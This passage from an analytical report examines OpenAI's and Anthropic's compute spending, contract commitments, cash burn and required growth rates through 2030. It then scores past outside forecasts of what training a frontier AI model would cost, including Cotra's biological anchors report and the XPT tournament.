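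Even that remainder depends on HSBC's schedule. If spending started at Brockman's $50 billion in 2026 and grew at a constant rate to total $1.4 trillion over eight years, only about $490 billion would be spent before the end of 2030, and the February target of $600 billion would be an increase. Another bank, Bernstein, produced an estimate close to that target in November 2026. Its analyst added up the computing contracts that OpenAI had disclosed and got $614 billion through 2030, with yearly payments peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*. The possible cut of $192 billion is only slightly larger than the $178 billion difference between the two banks' estimates, which cover nearly the same period.

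The definition probably changed as well. Altman's $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts comes to $47 billion per gigawatt, roughly the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre and filling it with chips. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so it pays those costs over the life of each contract, partly after 2030.

The forecast therefore changed mostly because it covered a different period, and probably also because OpenAI changed what it counted. OpenAI may also have trimmed its plans, but the totals aren't enough to tell. Cancelled contracts or a lower target in gigawatts would be much better evidence of a cut.

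### What OpenAI spent in 2024 and 2025

The Manila Times' source also said that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, under its $9 billion target. If the $8 billion were OpenAI's compute bill, the $600 billion plan would be 75 times what it spent on compute in 2025.

OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 can't have exceeded $34 billion, its total costs for the year according to audited accounts obtained by the newsletter writer Ed Zitron. Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion for cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers), according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). People familiar with the matter confirmed his figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026).

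The $8 billion is cash burn. The $9 billion target matches the cash burn that OpenAI forecast for 2025 that September, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) describes the $8 billion as cash burned. OpenAI also expected to spend just over $9 billion on training in 2025, but the $8 billion is very unlikely to be training spending, because Microsoft's research charges alone exceeded the training forecast.

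Cash burn also understates what OpenAI's operations cost. Revenue of $13.1 billion plus $8 billion of burn comes to about $21 billion, $13 billion less than the costs in the accounts. Companies can incur costs without spending cash that year by paying staff in shares or leaving bills unpaid. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

OpenAI's 2025 cash burn was 11% below its September forecast but 14% above its early-2025 forecast of $7 billion. The same source's claim that revenue beat a $10 billion projection also depends on which forecast is used, because by early 2025 OpenAI was already forecasting about $12.7 billion, according to The Decoder's figures.

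The best breakdown for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It starts from press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading its research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $6.8 billion. The total would be higher if OpenAI spread the cost over more than two years. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so the final quarter was still a projection. These amounts fit within the audited accounts, which show $7.8 billion for research and development and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue.

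Three figures for OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports of a $16 billion cloud bill. It also reports that Brockman's $50 billion figure for 2026 would be triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion. These charges may include some items other than compute and leave out other suppliers, and none of the three figures is exact. Compute for research and for serving customers could have cost at most $26.7 billion, the total of those two lines in OpenAI's accounts, including salaries.

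OpenAI's compute spending thus grew about 2.4 times from 2024 to 2025.

### The growth that the July forecast requires

The $856 billion in the July presentation requires spending to grow by about 93% a year over 2026 to 2030, based on the formula from the first section and the $16 billion cloud bill as the baseline. The planned total is 53.5 times the baseline, and the average planned year is 10.7 times. From the same baseline, the $600 billion version requires growth of 77% a year, and the $750 billion version requires 87%. Using Microsoft's $17.2 billion as the baseline lowers the rate for the July presentation to 90%.

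For years, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown faster than the plan requires, but from a much smaller base. Brockman testified that computing cost about $30 million in 2017, and growth from there to $16 billion in 2025 averages almost 120% a year. Doubling $30 million is far easier than doubling $200 billion, and in 2017 OpenAI didn't need a noticeable share of the world's chips.

Constant growth of 93% a year would bring compute spending to $428 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for that year. OpenAI probably expects spending to grow faster at first and more slowly later, since Brockman expected $50 billion in 2026 and constant growth would require only $31 billion. From $50 billion, spending would need to grow about 64% a year over the remaining four years.

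Based on the December figures, even $50 billion may be too low. OpenAI's expected revenue of $35 billion and burn of $45 billion imply payments of $80 billion in 2026. If compute makes up 77% of payments, as in the July presentation, it will cost about $61 billion this year, and the growth needed afterwards falls to 53% a year. OpenAI would be well ahead of schedule on spending, despite pausing some training in the second half of the year. It could still be behind on capacity if it paid higher prices for compute.

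### Checking the plans against power and buildings

OpenAI has disclosed that its rented data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips also do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

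The power figures are OpenAI's own. Epoch AI compared its result for 2025 with the number of chips that a $16 billion cloud bill would cover at plausible rental prices, and the two estimates were broadly similar. Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI counted only the power used by computing equipment. If OpenAI counted whole buildings, including cooling, the estimates should be up to 30% lower. But they also leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which might add 25%.

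OpenAI's spending and power plans are roughly consistent at 2025 prices. If its capacity grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, so the $16 billion for that year's use works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion in 2026 would rent an average of 3.9 gigawatts, or about 6 by the end of the year if growth is again steady. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected 5 to 6 gigawatts. The $428 billion in the last year of the constant-growth path would rent about 33 gigawatts, close to the 30 that Altman named, though prices will certainly change by then.

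OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. To reach that, capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold each year from the end of 2025, somewhat slower than before.

OpenAI made a narrower promise in January 2025, when it announced the Stargate data centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners and set a target of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, which is again the price of building and equipping data centres. Adding this $500 billion to OpenAI's compute forecasts would count some of the same capacity twice.

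According to OpenAI's disclosures, its capacity from all suppliers, including Microsoft, grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, so Stargate can have added at most 13% of its target by the end of that year. If outside forecasts for 2026 are right, OpenAI will have added between 4.4 and 5.4 gigawatts from all suppliers between Stargate's announcement and the end of 2026. Stargate's share must be smaller, and observers can confirm it only by checking each site.

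Satellite images show when builders clear the ground, close the roof and install cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst who counts the cooling units and knows their type can estimate the most power the building could use. Building permits give floor areas and sometimes costs. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of backup generators or gas turbines, and utility filings can show how much power a site may draw and from when.

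None of these records shows that chips are running. A permit gives the size a company is allowed to build, and cooling units may sit idle for months before servers arrive. At best, an outsider can count a building as operating only when it has a finished roof, working cooling and a power connection, and then look for evidence of who uses it. Epoch AI did some of this for a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it believes OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. Using satellite images and another firm's estimate, it could narrow the size of the cluster only to between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. That much uncertainty at each Stargate site would make it hard to tell whether a project was on schedule or well behind.

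### Whether OpenAI can pay

HSBC's analysts doubted in November 2025 that OpenAI could finance its contracts. They expected revenue of $213 billion in 2030 and a funding gap of $207 billion by then, even with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products reaching 44% of the world's adults. OpenAI's own forecast at the time implied only $69 billion of cash burn from 2026 to 2030, but six months later it was forecasting $305 billion. HSBC's estimate was clearly closer to that later figure than OpenAI's earlier forecast was, although a funding gap isn't the same as burn because it allows for money that a company already has or expects.

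OpenAI's supporters reply that revenue is growing faster than the sceptics assumed. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Ghaffary. The company now expects $35 billion of revenue for 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast in September 2025. New models raised its annualised revenue by about 20% in July 2026, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

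This is a good answer to HSBC's revenue forecast, but OpenAI's costs have grown faster still. Its September 2025 forecasts implied payments of $47 billion for 2026, and the December figures imply $80 billion. The extra $5 billion of revenue covers less than a sixth of that increase. In early 2025 OpenAI forecast a cash burn of $8 billion for 2026, which it has since raised to $17 billion, then $25 billion and now $45 billion.

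Burn is hard to forecast because it is the difference between two much larger sums. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue and $1,118 billion of payments. If revenue came in 10% lower and payments stayed the same, burn would rise by $84 billion, or 30%. In practice, some payments would fall too, because serving fewer customers takes less computing.

OpenAI also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That is only about twice the annual rate it expects in the last quarter of 2026, when it forecasts revenue of $13 billion, or $52 billion a year.

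OpenAI seems to have enough cash for 2027. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. After that it depends on investors and lenders, who have become more reluctant. OpenAI lowered the target of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion of it. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

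If OpenAI spends $61 billion on compute in 2026 and its annual spending then grows at a constant rate, for a total of $856 billion through 2030, 82% of that total falls in 2028 to 2030, when its present cash will probably be gone. Bernstein counts disclosed contracts for $614 billion of the total and warns that construction delays or cancelled projects could reduce that amount. OpenAI could most easily drop the other $242 billion, for which it has disclosed no contracts.

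## Anthropic's computing contracts and its past compute bill

Anthropic's plans are easier to check than OpenAI's because one legal document gives both its compute bill and its contracts. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing of its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and a week later filed an update, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with third-quarter results. The compute bill is fairly clear, but totals for the contracts range from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because people have counted different things.

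### The bill so far

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It was $7.3 billion for all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Anthropic spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

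| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $2.33bn | $1.16bn | $0.50 |
| July–December 2025 (by subtraction) | about $5.0bn | about $3.4bn | $0.69 |
| January–June 2026 | $8.95bn | $16.29bn | $1.82 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9bn | $17.0bn | $1.71 |

American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so the 2025 figure is a firmer baseline than the interim results for 2026.

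In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent most of its compute bill, at least $5.93 billion, on training, research (including safety research) and its own use of Claude. That was about five times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27%, or $2.38 billion, a year later. Free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million. Anthropic says that demand exceeded the compute it had, so it might have spent more on serving customers with more chips.

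Anthropic would save little by cancelling a training run, although research is the easiest budget to cut in many companies. It has promised to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it trains anything. It could use the chips to serve customers instead, but only if it had enough of them.

About $5 billion of the third-quarter capacity came from short-term deals, which Anthropic says cost far more than multi-year contracts. If all of that was expensed in that quarter, everything else cost $4.9 billion, less than the previous quarter's total of $5.6 billion. In that case, short-term purchases explain the whole increase, and part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

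Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames these purchases for the return to an operating loss, and Anthropic mostly does too. But the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Why the totals differ

| Total | Published in 2026 | Who added it up | What it covers |
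|---|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September | Reuters | Six suppliers in a confidential draft |
| $542–567bn | October | Fortune | $417bn of agreements, plus $125–150bn of reserved capacity |
| about $637bn | October | Kahawatungu | Seven named contracts |
| $782–807bn | October | Tom's Hardware | The same seven, plus AMD and the reserved capacity |
| $895.4bn | 2 November | Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases with fixed dollar amounts |
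| $900.9bn | 10 November | Anthropic | The same, updated |

Reuters' $518 billion is the sum of six amounts in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*: $161.2 billion for equipment leases from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI (which CNA calls xAI) and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. By the October filing, Google's minimum had risen to $114.5 billion, Microsoft's to $44.9 billion and SpaceXAI's upper limit to $120.5 billion. These changes raised the total for the same six suppliers by 10%, to about $571 billion. This increase is the only part of the rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion that is clearly a revision.

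The rest comes mainly from a wider count. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) left out AMD but added Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. The Tom's Hardware figure equals that total plus AMD and the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. Its upper end matches MarketWatch's $807 billion. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion was for cloud agreements. Unlike Reuters' count, it included Nscale and Lambda and apparently excluded Broadcom's leases.

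UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) relays Fortune's tally and dates the $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025. Anthropic probably signed most of them later, because its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, were only about $55 billion at that time.

The seven named contracts account for only about $643 billion of Anthropic's own $900.9 billion total, even after Google's commitment grew to about $121 billion by November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the total omits AMD and the reserved Google chips because neither deal has a fixed dollar amount. With both included, the total would pass $1 trillion.

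Long leases probably make up much of the missing $258 billion, since none of the named contracts runs past 2036 but Anthropic's payments continue until 2045. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, other companies supply the land, the power and the staff to run data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity. UA.News reports $125.2 billion of payments under five-year leases for this programme, though some may overlap with Broadcom's $161.2 billion.

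The $900.9 billion total in the final prospectus is "as of and after" 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). It therefore includes contracts Anthropic signed after the quarter ended, which may be why the total rose by $5.5 billion between the two November amendments.

### Which payments are fixed

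Tom's Hardware lists the exit terms for each contract in its tally. Grouped by how firmly they bind Anthropic, they look like this:

| What Anthropic owes | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lease payments, or a minimum regardless of use | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $430.6bn |
| Payment that depends on the supplier delivering | Nscale, Lambda | up to $85.9bn |
| Payment that either side can end on 90 days' notice | SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn |
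| No fixed dollar amount | AMD, suppliers of Google chips | $145–170bn |

A little over half of this tally is fixed. Anthropic had told investors that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Applying that percentage to the larger tally would overstate the fixed part by about $200 billion.

Google's contract is take-or-pay, like Amazon's. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, so if it used only $90 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $24.5 billion. The minimum averages $15.6 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic paid all its suppliers in 2025. Anthropic can get out of the commitment only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

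Even firm contracts depend somewhat on the supplier. Anthropic can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic pays Nscale only after it has received and accepted the capacity. Lambda still needs a lease on a building, and if it doesn't get one in time, either side can end $34.9 billion of its $41.3 billion deal.

### The SpaceXAI contract, clause by clause

SpaceXAI's contract has the largest gap between the headline amount and what Anthropic must pay. It is a series of agreements, signed between May and October 2026, to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

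**Amount.** Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion, with no minimum like the one in Google's contract.

SpaceX's prospectus, published in May, put the price of the first agreement at $1.25 billion a month. Under all the agreements together, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which the companies expect in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, five times Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

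The agreements extend into 2029. Reaching the $120.5 billion limit at $3.1 billion a month would take 39 months. Because payments are smaller in 2026, Anthropic would reach the limit only if it kept all the capacity until about autumn 2029.

The initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would pay until about the end of June. At the full rate, the seven months from December would come to about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the headline amount. After March, Anthropic would never be committed to more than about $9.3 billion at a time.

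The clause that protects Anthropic from overspending also makes its supply less secure, because it lets SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, end the contract too. Anthropic could lose a large block of computing power at three months' notice and have to replace it at short-term prices.

It isn't clear whether the $900.9 billion includes this deal at its upper limit. If it does, Anthropic could still avoid nearly $100 billion of its published commitments.

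### The growth that the contracts require

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic expected $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments, almost exactly half, to fall before the end of 2030. The same share of the newer total is about $450 billion. Adding the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent from January to September 2026 gives $469 billion for 2026 to 2030, or 64 times the $7.3 billion baseline. To reach that total at a constant growth rate, spending would have to rise by about 102% a year, roughly doubling every year for five years, like the invented developer's spending in the first section.

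That calculation assumes that the $5.5 billion added on 10 November has the same timing as the rest, and that growth is constant. The second assumption matters much more, and Anthropic has disclosed enough information to replace it.

Anthropic spent about $21.7 billion on compute in the year to September 2026. It owes $70.7 billion in the following year, or 3.3 times as much. It owes about $380 billion more over the 39 months after that, to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Yearly payments would need to grow by only about 25% a year from $70.7 billion to reach that total.

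So the contracts require one year of very steep growth and then fairly gentle growth. The steep year is a smaller jump than it looks, because its $70.7 billion is 1.8 times the $39.6 billion that four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would cost. Some of the new capacity will probably replace the expensive short-term deals.

The gentle growth afterwards doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to slow down, because companies sign few contracts years in advance. The total for 2029 will almost certainly rise before then. Payments after 2030 average only $30 billion a year, which reflects how little Anthropic has contracted for that period. OpenAI's $856 billion was a forecast of all its spending on computing power and infrastructure, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers only the contracts it has already signed, so it is closer to a minimum, apart from the amounts that Anthropic could cancel.

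The comparison is also between an accounting expense and promised payments. That difference could shift spending by about a year in either direction, but it can't turn a doubling into slow growth.

### How the choice of window changes the answer

Doubling each year looks slow compared with Anthropic's recent growth, but estimates of that growth vary widely with the dates chosen. Converting to a yearly rate means squaring the growth factor for a half-year, or raising it to the fourth power for a quarter.

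| Periods compared | Compute expense | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 to second half of 2025 | $2.33bn to $4.97bn | 4.5 |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | $4.97bn to $8.95bn | 3.2 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | $2.33bn to $8.95bn | 3.8 |
| First nine months of 2025 to first nine months of 2026 | $4.4bn to $18.8bn | 4.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 to third quarter of 2026 | $5.6bn to $9.9bn | nearly 10 |

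Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier. This is faster growth than in the first half. Three months before, in the summer of 2026, a sceptic could have argued from the first two rows that growth was already slowing, from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The 3.8-fold figure hides this drop because it is the geometric mean of the two.

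The last row deserves the least weight because it covers only two quarters, and raising the result to the fourth power magnifies the effect of a single burst of expensive short-term purchases. Comparing the same months of successive years is much safer. Anthropic's compute bill has recently grown faster than the doubling its contracts require, whichever window is used.

### Revenue per compute dollar

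Whether Anthropic can afford the contracts depends on how much revenue it earns for each dollar it spends on compute. That figure rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.71 in the third. Observer reports the inverse, compute spending as a share of revenue, which fell from 251% to 48% and then rose to 58%.

Much of the improvement came from timing. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it had in early 2026 reflected what it expected in late 2024 and early 2025. Customers then arrived faster than it had planned, and revenue grew while the supply of chips, in Anthropic's words, "did not fluctuate with in-period demand." Timing can also lower the ratio. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

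Anthropic's contracted compute payments for the year to September 2027 total $70.7 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year, it would earn about $0.96 per dollar spent on compute. To keep the ratio at $1.71, Anthropic would need about $121 billion of revenue, roughly three and a half times its revenue in the previous 12 months. Further short-term purchases, which Anthropic expects to make in the near term, would raise the revenue needed.

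Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed, calculates that 4% more revenue or a 7% lower compute bill would have eliminated Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. His arithmetic is right, but Anthropic paid $18.8 billion for compute in that period, and its computing contracts bring a much bigger bill.

### Modest plan or fixed burden

On the optimistic reading, the plan requires less growth than Anthropic has just achieved, and the company has used very little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. The critic Gary Marcus sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, while thezvi considers them modest in many ways and would bet on them at suitable odds.

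Sceptics are right that recent growth can't continue. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing 3.8-fold a year from 2025, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, more than eight times what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend in 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses.

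A high implied growth rate is a reason to doubt that a company will spend as much as it forecasts, but under a take-or-pay contract the company owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. Past growth in spending is therefore little help in judging the main risk, which is that revenue falls short while the payments continue. On the contracted schedule, compute will cost Anthropic an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its present pace.

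That seems achievable for a company whose revenue grew about 12-fold in the past year, but it is far from certain. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its revenue growth "may not be sustainable" and that it may need more financing "sooner than expected." It also lists late power connections and chip shortages as risks. Those would delay some payments as well as the computing, so they threaten Anthropic less than weak demand would.

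### Cash and suppliers' money

Anthropic had a large reserve of about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. As of 17 November, it planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It eventually sold 956 million at $83, raising $79.4 billion before fees. The widely quoted total of more than $107 billion, as in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), also includes a $26 billion private placement and about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders.

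About $237 billion in cash would cover the contracted payments into 2029, even if Anthropic earned nothing and had no other costs. The test is artificial, but it shows that a default in the next year or two is very unlikely. OpenAI's finances are much tighter.

Part of the cushion comes from companies that Anthropic has to pay. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the shares in the private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon has promised a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers compute, according to capefearadvisors. These suppliers have strong reasons to keep Anthropic solvent, but if demand for Claude fell, some would lose money on their Anthropic shares and make fewer sales.

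Broadcom provides the most extensive support. Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic is also most likely to need the loan when its revenue falls short.

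Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a separate $63 billion deal, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would still be short $11 billion. The resale price could well be low, because Google's chips suit fewer customers than Nvidia's.

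## Outside forecasts of what training a frontier model would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic plan for total spending, but outside forecasters have mostly tried to predict the cost of training a single frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Four such forecasts, made between 2020 and 2025, each used a different method. They are harder to score than company forecasts because developers have not published what their recent training runs cost, so the forecasts have to be checked against estimates.

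The oldest of these forecasts is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy, which required projecting spending on the largest training run over time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) compares her projection with answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) extends a trend line for training costs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out the compute behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

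### Three prices for one training run

If a developer rents its chips, the cost of a training run is the rent. If it owns them, an estimator can count part of the hardware's price, based on how much of its useful life the run used up, or the price of the whole cluster, since the developer needed all of it at once.

Dean thinks OpenAI's largest training run in 2024 took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four months. He estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 250,000 H100s on average that year, for $5.4 billion, or $21,600 per chip for the year. At that rate, using 100,000 chips for four months would cost $720 million. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full price of a 100,000-chip training system at $4 billion to $5 billion. If the system lasts four years, a four-month run accounts for a twelfth of that price.

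| Costing method | Cost of the same run | Error of a $1bn forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the hardware's price | $330–420m, before electricity | −67% to −58% |
| Rented time | about $720m | −28% |
| Whole cluster | $4–5bn | +300% to +400% |

The four-year life is an assumption, and a three-year life would raise the lowest cost by a third. Still, a $1 billion forecast could be much too high or much too low depending only on how the cost is calculated.

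All three methods leave out the cost of staff and of experiments before the final run. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Experiments may cost more than the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The investment firm BOND quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost "more like a billion", but it is unclear which of these costs he was including.

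### Cotra's billion dollars and the tournament's $35 million

Cotra forecast the compute cost, at rental prices, of the most expensive training run, whether or not the developer released the model. She expected it to be $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars (about $1.2 billion in 2025 prices). She expected spending to double roughly every two years after that and reach $100 billion in 2040.

She based the 2040 figure on how much a technology company could raise. The biggest companies held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash. Their market values were close to $1 trillion, and she thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of that for a promising enough project. A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions by 2040. She guessed that a whole project, with salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100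 billion for that run. She based the 2025 figure more on recent growth. It required spending to double every six months, which matched her understanding of the pace at the time.

At rental prices, the 2024 run in the table cost 28% less than Cotra's figure, or about 40% less after adjusting for inflation. A larger run in 2025 would narrow the gap, but there may not have been one. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and probably trained on about 100,000 H100s. Cotra's figure was somewhat too high, but close for a five-year forecast that required spending to grow about a thousandfold.

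Cotra's forecast would have looked much less accurate in 2023, when Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run so far had cost about $60 million. Hadshar noted that the forecast was more than ten times higher. Cotra had already written in August 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" because of the slump in technology shares.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend. That judgment relies on a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data, and is based on yearly growth rates, not the cost of any particular run. Her date for human-level AI now looks much too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. The later part of her spending path, from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, is more doubtful because it requires growth of only 36% a year,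 while OpenAI expected to triple its total compute spending in 2026. Her path could still hold if final training runs become a much smaller part of total compute spending.

The XPT forecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra and did much worse. The tournament asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, the median answer was $35 million among the 31 or 32 superforecasters who responded, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million, though only five or six of those experts specialised in AI. At rental prices, the 2024 run cost about 20 times the superforecasters' median and 12 times the experts'.

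OpenAI had probably exceeded both medians before the tournament ended. Dean reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 over three months in mid-2022, for an estimated $100 million. The forecasters kept updating their answers until 31 October 2022, but OpenAI didn't announce the model until the following March. Cotra had warned that the most expensive run at any time would probably be unpublished. The tournament's question covered unreleased models too, yet some forecasters argued for a lower forecast because the costliest experiments might stay secret.

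The superforecasters' median long-range forecasts imply that spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, rising from $35 million to about $300 million. By any of the three cost estimates, a developer had probably already spent more than the 2050 figure on one training run in 2024.

In their written reasons, some forecasters noted that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and many applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. Others cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of training data that would keep models small. One team looked at an older, very steep trend, which implied that the largest training run would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021. It pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million and that the trend would soon exceed any company's budget. The team was right to reject that trend, but it wrongly inferred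 from the trend's failure that costs had flattened out, when they were still more than doubling every year.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives no score for the compute question, but it describes the same kind of error on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't sceptical of all technology.

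### A trend line and a scenario

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted the share of the hardware's price that each run used up. If the trend continued, they projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their 90% confidence interval for the annual growth rate was 2.0 to 2.9. Over three years, the low end multiplies the cost by 8 and the high end by 24.

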